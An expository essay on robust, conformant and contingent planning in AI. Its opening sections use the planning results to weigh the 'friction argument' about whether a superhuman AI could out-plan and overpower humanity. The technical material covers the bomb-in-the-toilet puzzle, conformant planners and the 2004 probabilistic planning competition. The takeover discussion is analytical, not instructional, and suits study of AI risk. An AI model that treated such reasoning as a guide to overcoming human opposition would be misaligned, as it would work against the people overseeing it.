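# Robust, contingent and risk-sensitive planning in artificial intelligence, and what safety margins cost

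## The friction argument and the trade it assumes

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out what to do before doing it. A planner is a program that takes a description of the present situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and computes which actions to take. The simplest planners assume that the description is true, that every action has exactly the effect the model gives it, and that nothing changes unless the planner acts. These assumptions rarely hold for long outside a puzzle. Lorries break down, sensors miss things, messages arrive late, and other people act on their own plans. Friction means the accidents, delays, errors and missing information that make real operations depart from the plan.

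Researchers have built several defences. Some programs search for one fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting point. Others write plans with branches and use observations to choose which branch to follow. Others optimize for the worst model in a set of plausible ones, for the average over a worst fraction of outcomes (conditional value at risk), or for reward under a cap on the probability of failure (a chance constraint). All of these methods are meant to provide margin, meaning spare distance, time, resources or options that keep a plan working when things go worse than expected. Margin requires giving something up, and how much varies a great deal from one problem to the next.

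That variation bears on a dispute about AI risk. People who fear that a superhuman AI system could overpower humanity usually imagine one that plans far better than its opponents. Some sceptics doubt that better planning gives so large an advantage in a world this messy. The natural reply is that a good planner would plan for that, and would accept a less efficient plan in return for a more robust one. Planning research has evidence on whether it could do this, whether it would, and how much efficiency it would lose.

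### From Clausewitz's traveller to a pinball table

The term "friction" comes from the Prussian general Clausewitz. In *On War*, he describes a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of his journey by evening, four or five leagues on the high road with post-horses. At the second-to-last station he finds no horses, or bad ones. He then meets hills, poor roads and darkness, and is glad to reach any miserable lodging.

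On this account, war works the same way but with far more parts. An army is made up of people, and even the least important man in a battalion can cause a delay. Friction therefore occurs throughout an army, rather than at a few points as in a machine, and chance can enter anywhere. Fog can keep a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. The next chapter, *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, groups danger, bodily exertion, information and friction under the heading of a general friction.

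Clausewitz wrote that an iron will can overcome friction but crushes the army along with the obstacles, so he already saw a trade-off. He wanted generals who know friction well enough to overcome it where they can, and who do not expect a precision that it rules out. He did not conclude that planning is useless, and he thought less of over-anxious generals. But he also held that nobody can learn to handle friction from theory, only through experience and the judgment that comes with practice, which is awkward for anyone who expects a much better calculator to make a much better general.

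The modern version of the argument relies on chaos theory rather than fog. Several of its texts come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of advanced AI. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. Better instruments help very little. A measurement 625 times finer extends the prediction by only four bounces, because four bounces multiply the error by 625. The Lyapunov exponent is the exponential rate at which such errors grow. When it is positive, the system can be predicted only up to a finite horizon. Ganguly (2025) treats this horizon as one of two limits on algorithmic intelligence, along with the incompleteness of formal systems that Gödel proved.

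More generally, Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that a superintelligence would still face limits even if only physics constrained its computation and memory. In chaotic systems, extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Weather simulations, for example, are useful for some days, but after about ten they do worse than a guess from historical climate data. A related AI Impacts page uses three games to classify skills. Anyone can play perfect tic-tac-toe, machines have beaten the best humans at chess since 1997, and in pinball neither humans nor machines can plan the next move when the ball will bounce more than a few times.

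Heninger and Johnson note that in simple chaotic systems a forecaster can still predict the statistics of the motion, even when the ​particular path is unpredictable. This matters a good deal for planning because many plans need only the statistics. An insurer, for example, doesn't have to know whose house will burn. In messier systems the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, or depend on how the system started, and the forecaster can't predict even those.

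Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, came closest to applying the idea to schemes for power. In a list of gaps in the standard argument for AI risk, she described a possible world in which schemes can get only slightly more complicated than today's before uncertainty overwhelms the planning. She herself guessed that there is plenty of room to exceed human performance, though she did not find this obvious.

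The friction argument has three premises. The first, from Clausewitz, is that ambitious operations depend on many steps, and chance can disrupt any of them. The second, from the chaos writers, is that past some horizon no amount of intelligence can predict chance events. The third, from Heninger, is that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that does consistently well. The conclusion is that the cleverer planner's advantage shrinks as the operation gets longer and messier. Heninger's critics attacked the third premise.

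### The reply

Heninger himself noted that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and avoid the disks. He called the result a pretty boring game. In the comments on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* at LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate on AI risk, one reader pointed out that a boring game with an enormous score is exactly what a capable player would want. Another quoted the essayist Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, until fatigue stops them. If that is right, being unable to predict the ball's path after 12 bounces does not usefully limit a player's score.

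The critics also separated prediction from control. A commenter in the same thread argued that faster reactions, better predictions and stronger interventions can substitute for one another. The commenter's example was the hot plasma in a fusion reactor, which fast but fairly simple controllers hold in place even though it is chaotic. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a post written in answer to the chaos argument, objects that the argument proves too much, since humans plan successfully in the same chaotic world. To put a limit on what a machine could add, a sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the exploitable regularity and that there is no way around the chaotic parts.

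I think that last demand is fair against anyone who wants a proof, and too strong against someone who only doubts.

Control also has weaknesses. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post observed that a chaotic system stops doing what the controller wanted once the connection drops, and that other agents with tighter feedback loops need much less intelligence to cancel a distant planner's nudges. Neither problem arises in pinball, where the player has no opponent and is always at the flippers. Clausewitz's general faces both, because he has an enemy and his reports get lost in the fog of war.

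This leaves plans that need neither long-range prediction nor constant control. Another reader of Heninger and Johnson wrote that people cope with weather partly by forecasting it and partly by developing ways to handle whatever comes. According to a further comment, the same applies to AI systems, because a sensible user would ask them for plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things.

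The full reply goes one step further and is a reconstruction from these pieces. In it, a stronger planner knows about friction, so it chooses plans that tolerate surprise, with spare time, second routes and few steps that everything else depends on. These plans are somewhat less efficient, but the planner is so far ahead that it can accept the loss. The tolerant plans come from the commenters, while the reconstruction adds the efficiency loss and the assumption that it will be small enough.

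### Six for certain, or ten with luck

Some invented numbers for Clausewitz's traveller make the trade exact. His state, the description of the situation on which his choice depends, is that he is at the second-to-last station at dusk. He has two possible actions: staying at the inn, which is worth 6 for certain, and riding on, which is worth 10 if he gets through and 0 if he spends the night in a ditch. His best estimate is that he gets through with probability 0.8. This single best estimate of how the world behaves is the nominal model, and under it riding on is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average.

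A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Here there is only one situation, so a policy specifies one action. With a chain of stations and a choice at each, the problem becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy's nominal performance is how well it does if the nominal model is right, which is 8 for riding on and 6 for staying.

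Now suppose the traveller does not trust his 0.8. He can replace it with an uncertainty set, the collection of models he wants protection against. He finds the worst model in the set for each policy, then picks the policy whose worst case is best. If the probability may be as low as 0.5, riding on is worth only 5 in the worst case, so he stays, giving up 2 of nominal value to gain 1 in the worst case. If the probability cannot fall below 0.7, riding on is worth at least 7, so the robust choice is the same as the nominal one and he gives up no nominal value.

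| Lowest probability in the set | Worst case of riding on | Robust choice | Nominal value given up | Gain in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | ride on | 0 | 0 |
| 0.59 | 5.9 | stay | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | stay | 2 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | stay | 2 | 4 |

Nothing changes as the lower limit falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Just below 0.6, the traveller loses the full 2 and at first gains almost no protection in return. A planner that makes its uncertainty set slightly too wide can lose the full amount for a tenth of a point of protection.

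A set that is too narrow causes the opposite problem. If the traveller assumes the probability is at least 0.7 when it is actually 0.5, he rides on expecting to average at least 7 but averages 5. Worse, no probability in the set accounts for a kind of event missing from the model (novelty), such as bandits at the inn.

### What the margin costs

Bertsimas and Sim (2004) named the traveller's loss in their optimization paper *The Price of Robustness*. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues, 2025) defines the price of robustness as the performance that a robust solution loses in the nominal scenario because it also hedges against all the others. For the traveller this is 8 − 6 = 2. Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how bad the bad cases are and how often they occur, and the definition includes neither.

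The chemical plants in that work show one way to sacrifice less performance for safety. An engineer has to fix the size of the equipment before anyone knows the exact properties of the materials, but the operators can still change a reactor's temperature afterwards. Schwientek and colleagues therefore look for the equipment that does best in the worst scenario, assuming the operators respond as well as possible to whatever scenario occurs. This can make the design less pessimistic than one that fixes everything at the start.

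The traveller can do the same if a coachman coming the other way tells him whether the road is passable. He rides on if it is and otherwise stays, which averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 under the nominal model. That beats both fixed choices, and he never gets less than 6. A safety margin can therefore come from getting information instead of accepting a worse plan. Here the news is worth getting if doing so lowers his payoff by less than 1.2, provided that it is true and arrives before he has to choose.

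Safety margins can require more computation as well as sacrificing reward. In the method of Schwientek and colleagues, each scenario adds its own copy of the adjustable decisions and its own constraints, so the problem grows quickly. To limit this growth, they start with a few scenarios, often just the nominal one, and solve the problem. They then check which other scenarios would do the most damage, add those, and repeat until no new ones turn up. They check only a finite list of scenarios, so they may miss a worst case that lies between two entries.

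A third way to reduce the need for caution is to collect more data. Suppose the traveller has watched ten riders set out and eight get through. A rough interval of two standard errors around 0.8 reaches down to about 0.55, and the robust choice is to stay. After a hundred riders and eighty successes, the interval reaches down only to 0.72, and he can ride on without giving anything up. The extra ninety observations have removed the need for caution, but they required ninety more journeys, and they are useful only if the road has not changed in the meantime.

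Spare time can also make a plan more reliable. If an operation has twenty steps that each work 95% of the time, and failures are independent, all twenty succeed only about 36% of the time. Allowing time for a second attempt at each step raises that to about 95%, and the operation needs only about one extra attempt on average. This is the most attractive case for the reply, because a little slack, mostly unused, makes a likely failure a likely success. But the gain depends entirely on the second attempt being independent of the first. If the rain that stopped the first attempt also stops the second, the extra time doesn't help.

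### Three claims inside the reply

The reply first requires that some plan exists that gives up efficiency in return for protection. One commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* imagined a Markov decision process with two actions, one leading into total chaos and the other paying the maximum reward. Any competent learner would take the second without needing to understand the chaos, but the example has the safe action built in. Without a safe action, even a very capable planner has no protection to trade efficiency for. Whether real problems contain such an action, and whether a planner can find it in reasonable time, has to be checked case by case.

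The argument also needs capable planners to make the trade, and capability alone does not ensure that they will. A planner that maximizes the average under the nominal model rides on every time, and a faster computer only makes its estimate of 8 more precise. Uncertainty about the 0.8 does not change this. If the traveller spreads his belief over many probabilities that average 0.8, riding on is still worth 8 to him. The choice depends on the objective. He stays if he guards against the worst model in a set, or if failure is bad enough. With a loss of 20 in place of the 0, riding on averages 4, and the plain maximizer stays at the inn too. The relevant evidence is therefore what planners were built or trained to maximize, and whether the more capable ones keep more margin without being asked to.

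Last, the loss from caution has to be bearable, and in a conflict that depends on the opponent. Suppose the traveller is racing a rival who will certainly score 5. He wins every time by staying, so the 2 points he gives up don't matter. If the rival will certainly score 7, he loses every time by staying, and can win only by riding on, with a one in five chance of ending up in the ditch. A planner far ahead of its rivals can be cautious in ways that would make one with a narrow lead lose. So for an AI system facing human opposition, the reward, computation, data or time it gives up to be cautious means little until we compare it with the size of its lead.

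## Acting without sensing in the bomb-in-the-toilet problem

Conformant planning is for problems in which the agent, unlike Clausewitz's traveller waiting for news of the road, will get no new information. A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state without sensing. The planner gets those states as a list or as a formula that describes them.

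In *Conformant Graphplan*, Smith and Weld (1998) take the field's standard puzzle from a 1987 article by Drew McDermott. One of several packages contains a bomb, and nobody can tell which. Dunking a package in a toilet disarms any bomb inside and does nothing to a harmless package, so the solution is to dunk them all.

With p packages this takes p actions, whereas someone who knew which package held the bomb would need one. If the nominal model includes only one suspect package, the robust plan therefore needs p − 1 extra dunks. In a harder version, each dunk clogs the toilet, which must be flushed before the next dunk. The plan then has p dunks and p − 1 flushes, or 2p − 1 actions.

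A belief state is the set of states that are possible given the planner's information, or a probability distribution over those states. With three packages, the belief state always contains three possibilities, and each row below shows all three after one more action.

| Action | If the bomb was in 1 | If it was in 2 | If it was in 3 | Toilet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | armed | armed | armed | clear |
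| dunk 1 | disarmed | armed | armed | clogged |
| flush | disarmed | armed | armed | clear |
| dunk 2 | disarmed | disarmed | armed | clogged |
| flush | disarmed | disarmed | armed | clear |
| dunk 3 | disarmed | disarmed | disarmed | clogged |

The goal is certain only after the last action. If the bomb was in package 1, the other four actions were unnecessary, but the person at the toilet cannot know to stop.

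### Walls and corners

The bomb plan is long because each dunk deals with one possibility. Some actions deal with many at once by bringing different starting states to the same state. Palacios and Geffner (2009), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, tested planners on a square grid where an agent must reach the centre without knowing where it starts. The problem is solvable because a move into the wall has no effect. On a 96 × 96 grid, 95 moves to the left put the agent against the left wall from any of the 9,216 squares, and 95 moves down then put it in the corner. From there it can count its steps to the centre.

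Palacios and Geffner's planner found a plan of 285 actions for this grid. An agent that knew its square would need about 48 moves on average, so not knowing it makes the trip about six times as long. That ratio stays roughly the same on larger grids, but in the bomb puzzle it grows with each extra package.

Robots can use walls in the same way. In 1988 Michael Erdmann and Matthew Mason described a robot that tilts a tray so that a loose object slides against the sides, which removes uncertainty about the object's position. *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) cites their work as a way to bring objects with unknown positions into a desired state without sensing. It calls such contacts manipulation funnels. Its planner combines them with touch sensing, because the combination can handle more uncertainty than conformant plans or funnels alone.

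Smith and Weld give a household example. Finding out whether a work surface is clean may be difficult, but cleaning it is easy. Cleaning it anyway takes a few minutes and removes the need to check. A conformant plan takes little effort when the agent has an action like this that forces the world into a known condition.

### Searching without listing every world

The computation needed to find the plan is separate from the actions needed to carry it out. A world described by n yes-or-no facts can have 2ⁿ states, and a belief state can be almost any set of these. Conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete in general, so its hardest cases can require memory that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. Researchers have built three generations of planners to try to avoid that worst case.

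Smith and Weld's program, Conformant Graphplan, extends the planner Graphplan. Graphplan builds a layered graph whose first layer holds the facts true at the start. The next layer holds the actions those facts permit, the third holds the facts those actions could make true, and so on. It marks pairs of facts or actions that cannot occur together. When all the goals appear in one layer without a conflict, it searches backwards for a plan. Conformant Graphplan builds one such graph for each possible world, which here means one for each package that may hold the bomb.

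However, an agent without sensors cannot confine an action to one world. Dunking package 1 is useful in the world where it holds the bomb, but only clogs the toilet in the world where package 2 does. The program therefore checks what each chosen action would do in all the other worlds and looks for ways to prevent any harmful effects. With two packages, one toilet and no flush, either dunk would block the other, so no conformant plan exists.

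On a Macintosh of the time, Conformant Graphplan solved the two-package problem with one toilet and a flush in 0.009 seconds and the six-package problem in 0.94 seconds. It solved the five-package problem in 0.21 seconds, while UDTPOP, an earlier planner, took 149 seconds. But seven packages slowed Conformant Graphplan down badly, because they can go into the toilet in 5,040 equally good orders and the program spent its time going through them.

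Smith and Weld also added unknown facts unrelated to the bomb, each of which doubled the number of possible worlds. With six packages, one such fact raised the planning time from 0.94 seconds to 38 seconds, and with two the program found no plan within five minutes. The correct plan was still the same eleven actions, so the extra computation added no protection.

In 2004, Brafman and Hoffmann's *Conformant Planning via Heuristic Forward Search* presented Conformant-FF, a planner that represents a belief state by the formula for the starting situation plus the actions taken so far, rather than by a list of worlds. To test whether a fact is certain after n actions, it writes a formula for the starting situation and the effects of each action, then adds the claim that the fact is false at step n. It passes the result to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for a way to make a formula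 true. If there is none, the fact holds whatever the starting state was.

After the first two dunks in the three-package puzzle, for instance, the solver can satisfy the formula by placing an armed bomb in package 3. After the third dunk, it can't satisfy the formula, so the bomb must be disarmed. This method uses much less memory than a list of worlds, but the solver has to reason through the whole action sequence again at each step.

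Conformant-FF solved the problem with 100 packages and 100 toilets in 2.39 seconds, but took 113.7 seconds with 100 packages and one toilet. *Conformant Planning for Domains with Constraints* (2005) reports a similar time of 121.8 seconds for Conformant-FF on the one-toilet problem. The paper's own planner, which tracks an approximation of what is certain and can miss plans that exist, took 36.6 seconds, and a third planner, KACMBP, took 3.9. All three returned one-toilet plans of 199 actions, so the faster planners did not find shorter plans.

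### Turning uncertainty into ordinary facts

Palacios and Geffner's method translates the conformant problem into a classical one, in which the planner knows the starting state and the effect of every action. It then runs an existing classical planner on the result.

The translation introduces conditional facts, written KL/t in the paper, which mean that if t was true at the start, L is true now. For three packages, these include "if the bomb was in package 1, it is disarmed" and the equivalents for packages 2 and 3. All three are false at first, and each dunk makes one of them true. Once all three are true, a bookkeeping action called a merge derives that the bomb is disarmed. The classical planner treats the conditionals as ordinary facts. Deleting the merges from its plan gives the conformant plan.

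The translation also has to remove a conditional fact when an action might undo it. In Palacios and Geffner's example, an object is at location 1 or 2, and a robot must bring it to location 3. Picking up at the wrong location does nothing, but if the robot is already holding the object, "pick up" puts it down. The correct plan is to pick up at 1, drop at 3, pick up at 2 and drop at 3. Without the first drop, the plan fails if the object started at 1, because the second pick-up puts the object down at 2.

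The size of the translated problem depends on the original problem's conformant width. The starting uncertainty comes in pieces, such as "the bomb is in package 1, 2 or 3". The width of a goal or an action's precondition is the smallest number of pieces that must be split into cases together to settle all the pieces that can affect it. The problem's width is the largest of these numbers. A complete translation grows exponentially with the width, but when the width is fixed it grows only polynomially with the rest of the problem.

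The bomb puzzle has width 1 however many packages there are, as did most of the benchmarks of the time. When the width is small, a planner can check a few cases instead of a great many states. Suppose at least one of 20 switches works, and pressing a working switch turns on a lamp for good. There are 1,048,575 combinations of working and broken switches, but a plan that succeeds in the 20 cases where exactly one switch works will succeed in all the others.

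Width can also grow with the size of the problem. When a robot has to collect m objects from unknown places and can hold only one at a time, the width is m, because the location of every object affects whether the robot's hand is empty.

Palacios and Geffner compared their planner, T0, with older planners under limits of two hours and 2.1 gigabytes of memory. One of these, KACMBP, stores belief states in compact decision diagrams and gives priority to actions that reduce the number of possible states.

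| Problem | T0 | Conformant-FF | KACMBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 packages, 1 toilet | 0.5 s | 56.7 s | 1.9 s |
| 100 packages, 100 toilets | 9.4 s | 1 s | over 2 hours |
| Safe with 100 possible combinations | 2.5 s | 1,252 s | 8.6 s |
| Centre of a 96 × 96 grid | 50.2 s | failed on smaller grids | 0.3 s |
| Sorting network with 10 inputs | out of memory | could not read the goal | 0.1 s |

No planner is best on every problem. T0's translation becomes enormous on the sorting network problem, which has maximum width. T0 won the conformant track of the International Planning Competition in 2006. In the 2008 competition, which allowed 20 minutes per problem, the organizers reported that T0 solved 36 of 163 problems and the winner, CpA(H), solved 86. Palacios and Geffner suspect that two entries in the organizers' results are mistakes, and they trace many of T0's failures to a bug. After they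 fixed it, T0 solved 60 of the 90 problems in the largest group, up from 20.

### Long plans and missing ones

The extra length of a conformant plan varies enormously. Brafman and Hoffmann tested a task in which a robot carries keys through a grid with locked squares. The classical version of their planner found a plan of 174 steps when given the shape of every lock. When certain locks could have either of two shapes, Conformant-FF's plan took 194 steps. It took 214 with three possible shapes and 254 with four. Four possible shapes therefore added 46% to the classical plan, mostly because the robot had to carry more keys. Much of the task was the same whatever shapes the locks had, and Brafman and Hoffmann expect real problems to be uncertain only in parts.

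At the other extreme, a robot must find one object on an 8 × 8 grid and put it in a bin, using a hand that must be empty before each pick-up. Without sensors, it has to try every square and go to the bin after each attempt in case it is holding something. T0's plan has 1,316 actions. If the object's location were known, 30 would be enough: at most 14 moves to the object, at most 14 to the bin, a pick-up and a drop.

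Some of the length comes from the planner, though. In a version of the centre-finding problem where the agent starts in one of the four corners of an 80 × 80 grid, T0 found a plan of 1,798 actions in 38 seconds. MBP, an older relative of KACMBP, took 650 seconds to find one of 240. Judging by T0's plan would therefore overstate the number of actions needed for safety more than sevenfold. With more time or a better search method, a planner can sometimes find an equally safe plan with far fewer actions.

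Other problems have no fixed sequence of actions that is sure to work. In the omelette problem, a cook has to break a number of eggs into a bowl. A bad egg spoils the bowl, and the cook can only discover a bad egg by breaking it. Conformant-FF took 3.74 seconds to prove that no fixed sequence guarantees a good omelette with 20 eggs, by searching all the belief states it could reach. Brafman and Hoffmann had simplified the problem so that breaking an egg has the same unknown result every time.

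### When the list of starting states is wrong

The guarantee covers only the starting states on the list. If the bomb is in a fourth package that someone left in the hall, all five actions in the table will go as planned and the bomb will still be armed. A conformant plan also gives no warning, because it includes no observation that could reveal the mistake.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes how this can happen in practice. It concerns contingent plans, which have branches chosen by observation, but its criticism of the starting list also applies here. The usual formulation assumes that the list of possible starting states is correct, but records of lunar equipment become inaccurate over time. It also assumes that actions always work and that mistakes can be repaired, but a robot's grasp sometimes fails and a rover cannot restore a damaged connector.

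Recent work on robots with cameras tries to build the list automatically. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, assigns a probability to each fact about a scene. An algorithm then goes through complete states, starting with the most likely, and keeps those that satisfy the known constraints. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) also uses constraints from the task, and adjusts its probabilities to fit them. In a kitchen, one constraint might be that a cup cannot be on two shelves at once.

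The paper on probabilistic grounding proves a sufficient condition for the true state to be on the list. The condition uses the model's total error, which is the sum, over all facts, of the distance between the assigned probability and the truth (1 or 0). This is useful for testing the system on scenes where people know the true state. The robot cannot calculate the error during a real task, because it would need to know the true state to do so.

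These probabilities also allow a weaker goal. In conformant probabilistic planning, a fixed sequence of actions must succeed with at least a stated probability. If each of 100 packages is equally likely to hold the bomb, meeting a 90% requirement still takes 90 dunks and 89 flushes, only 20 actions fewer than guaranteeing success. If the camera gives one package a probability of 0.9, a single dunk meets the requirement. Almost all of this reduction comes from the camera's information, and it is real only if the 0.9 is accurate.

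### A hundred toilets or one detector

Adding toilets can shorten a conformant plan. The plan lengths that Palacios and Geffner report for 100 packages fit the formula 2p − t, where p is the number of packages and t is the number of toilets, with t no larger than p. One toilet gives 199 actions, ten give 190, and a hundred give 100. Each added toilet saves one flush until there are a hundred, after which more toilets save nothing because every package still has to go into one.

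With a single toilet and a detector that can tell whether a group of packages includes the bomb, testing half the remaining packages each time finds the bomb in at most seven readings, since 2⁷ is 128. One dunk then disarms it, for a total of at most eight actions. Even a detector that works on one package at a time needs only about 50 readings on average. Sensing makes an even greater difference in the omelette problem, because checking eggs before they go into the bowl makes a safe plan possible, provided there are enough good eggs.

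Smith and Weld recommend plans with sensing when observing takes little effort and physical actions take a lot or are dangerous. Palacios and Geffner acknowledge that few practical problems are purely conformant, and see their methods partly as components for planners that can observe. But a detector can be wrong. If each reading is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all seven are right only about 93% of the time. Dunking every package takes 199 actions but doesn't rely on the detector's readings.

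## Plans that branch, and the replanner that beat probabilistic planners in 2004

A contingent plan for the bomb puzzle can branch on a detector's readings. Suppose there are three packages, one toilet and a detector that checks one package at a time. The plan is to test package 1 and dunk it if the detector beeps. If the detector stays silent, the plan is to test package 2, then dunk package 2 if the detector beeps and package 3 if it doesn't. This takes at most three actions, and an average of 2.67 if the bomb is equally likely to be in any package, while the conformant plan always takes five.

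The written plan also contains five actions (two tests and three dunks), but the agent carries out only two or three of them. The others are for readings that did not occur. Much of the margin in a contingent plan consists of unused branches like these, which the planner has to compute before the agent starts.

### Every branch must reach the goal

A planner can find contingent plans by searching an AND-OR graph of belief states. At an OR node it chooses an action, and one good action is enough. A sensing action leads to an AND node, which has one child for each possible reading. The planner cannot choose the reading, so it needs a plan for every child.

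With three packages, the search starts from the belief state {1, 2, 3}, the packages that may contain the bomb. Testing package 1 splits this into {1} after a beep and {2, 3} after silence. One dunk reaches the goal from {1}, so the program marks {1} as solved. Testing package 2 splits {2, 3} into {2} and {3}, each of which also needs one dunk. The program can now mark {2, 3} as solved, and then {1, 2, 3}. If one branch could not reach the goal, the program would have to try a different action higher up. A conformant plan is the special case with no AND nodes.

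The number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of observations. Ten yes-or-no observations in a row can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches, and twenty can produce more than a million. Ten observations with three possible readings each can produce 59,049. The package plan stays small because a beep ends the search, so p packages need only p branches.

Branches can also merge. If Clausewitz's traveller passes ten stations, and each may or may not have fresh horses, he faces 1,024 combinations. He can handle them all with one rule, which is to take fresh horses where there are any and otherwise rest the old ones. This works if his best choice at each station doesn't depend on what he found at the earlier ones. Contingent planning problems don't always have such a simple rule. In general, contingent planning is 2-EXP-complete, so the hardest cases can take time that grows doubly exponentially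 with the size of the problem.

In 2005 Jörg Hoffmann and Ronen Brafman adapted their planner Conformant-FF to this search, calling the new version Contingent-FF. It represents belief states in the same way, but records observations as well as actions. To decide where to search next, it estimates the distance to the goal in a simplified problem where actions never undo anything and plans need no branches. These simplifications make the estimate fast to compute, but the program still has to build every branch of the real plan.

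The guarantee depends on the sensor model as well as the list of starting states. If the detector misses the bomb in package 1 and correctly detects nothing in package 2, the agent dunks package 3 and stops with the bomb still armed.

### Trying again until it works

The effects of the actions in this example are certain, but many real actions sometimes fail. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) describes a version of Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, in which a block slips onto the table with probability 0.25 whenever the agent picks it up or puts it down.

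A strong plan reaches the goal within a fixed number of steps whatever happens. No strong plan exists for building a tower here, because a block can slip any number of times. A strong cyclic plan may repeat steps, as long as the goal can still be reached from every situation the plan can lead to. It is certain to succeed eventually if any outcome that repeatedly has a chance to occur eventually does. Each lift works three times in four, so the agent needs an average of 1.33 tries per lift.

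The guarantee doesn't limit how long the plan takes. In Zeno Travel, another problem that Younes and colleagues describe, each attempt to finish boarding an aircraft succeeds with probability 1/20. Boarding takes 20 attempts on average, and about one boarding in 170 is still unfinished after 100 attempts. A strong cyclic planner that ignores probabilities treats the aircraft and the blocks the same way. If the real aircraft's door has jammed and boarding is impossible, the agent will keep trying forever.

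### A competition without much need for probability

The International Planning Competition held its first probabilistic track in 2004. Ten planners from seven groups entered, and most solved Markov decision processes. A server simulated the world, sending each planner the current state and receiving an action in return. For each of the 20 problems, a planner had 15 minutes to make 30 attempts. The winner, FF-Replan, ignored the probabilities once it had started to plan.

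The replanner, described in *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007), first replaced every uncertain action with one that always had its most likely outcome. In its version of Blocksworld, for example, blocks never slipped. It gave this simplified problem to FF, a fast classical planner, and followed the resulting plan until something unexpected happened. Then it replanned, computing a new plan from the state it had reached.

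After the competition, Yoon and colleagues tested a second version that turned every possible outcome of an action into a separate action. FF could then plan as if it could choose whether picking up a block succeeded, just as it chose which block to pick up.

The table adds up their results for both versions and for two planners that reasoned about probabilities, NMRDPP and mGPT. NMRDPP solves decision processes. mGPT, by Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner, came second overall. It searches through possible outcomes, focusing on states that look relevant to reaching the goal. According to *mGPT* (2011), when its usual distance estimate was too poor, it switched to another search method that used FF's estimate.

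| Planner | Successes on 14 Blocksworld and Boxworld problems (420 attempts) | Successes on the other 6 problems (180 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| FF-Replan, most likely outcomes (2004 winner) | 360 | 54 |
| mGPT | 150 | 106 |
| NMRDPP | 30 | 87 |
| FF-Replan, all outcomes (tested later) | 420 | 112 |

FF-Replan won because of the problems in the first column. In Boxworld, a delivery puzzle, a truck goes to the wrong city with probability 0.2 but can drive on from there. Dropping a block is equally harmless. These problems are hard because they have so many possible arrangements, and FF handled that better than the decision-process solvers. Younes and colleagues, who organized the track, concluded that too many of the problems were ordinary planning problems with some noise added.

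FF-Replan's results in Zeno Travel depended on which outcomes it considered. An attempt to finish boarding will most likely have no effect. The 2004 version, which kept only the most likely outcome of each action, therefore planned as if nobody could ever board, and it failed all 30 attempts. The all-outcomes version assumed that boarding would work, tried again whenever it didn't, and succeeded every time.

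### Nine moves or seventeen

The organizers had designed some of the other problems to defeat replanners. In Tireworld, each move has a 0.15 probability of giving the car a flat tyre, and the car can carry one spare. A flat without a spare is a dead end, a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal.

The shortest route has nine moves and passes no spare tyres, so its chance of success is 0.85⁹, or about 0.23. A longer route collects spares on the way, with three moves to the first spare, three stretches of four moves between spares, and two more moves to the destination. That makes up to 17 moves, plus stops to load tyres. Younes and colleagues calculate that the best strategy succeeds with probability 0.57. The more robust route therefore adds up to eight moves and a few stops, but more than doubles the chance of arriving.

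The competition results agree closely with these calculations. FF-Replan arrived in 7 of 30 attempts, compared with about 7 expected for the shortest route. mGPT arrived in 16, compared with about 17 expected for the best strategy. FF-Replan had no reason to collect spares, because in its model tyres never went flat. The all-outcomes version also arrived 7 times, because although its model included flats, it could always choose the outcome in which the tyre stayed intact.

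A second version of Tireworld lets a stranded driver call for roadside assistance, so there are no dead ends. Each call loses the driver 100 points, as much as arriving earns, so it is better to give up than to call. FF-Replan arrived in all 30 attempts but did not earn a positive score. Probapop, which made fixed plans without sensing, arrived only six times but did earn one. Any other planner with a positive score may have benefited from a server bug.

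Hasty stacking has worse consequences in Exploding Blocksworld. Each time the agent puts down a block that hasn't exploded, there is a 30% chance that it explodes and destroys whatever is underneath. After exploding, the block is safe. Unstacking seven unexploded blocks onto the table destroys the table with probability 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. The best plan sets off some blocks on top of blocks that the final towers don't need, and succeeds 49% of the time.

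The two versions of FF-Replan succeeded in 3 and 5 of 30 attempts on this problem, and none of the other planners, including those that reasoned about probabilities, succeeded. On the three problems with dead ends (this one, the first Tireworld and a version of the Towers of Hanoi in which disks can get lost), the all-outcomes version had 23 successes in 90 attempts, while NMRDPP had 24 and mGPT had 16. An ideal planner would average about 50, based on the success rates that Younes and colleagues calculate. Leaving a safety margin raised the chance of success on these problems, but a planner had only a limited time to find a plan with that margin.

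FF-Replan also ran short of time in Fileworld, where the agent learns each file's folder only when it checks, and all five folders are equally likely. A replanner's guess at the folder will be wrong four times out of five. The 2004 version completed 14 of 30 attempts at an average of 60 seconds each, which used 14 of its 15 minutes. mGPT completed all 30 at two seconds each.

### The climber on the roof

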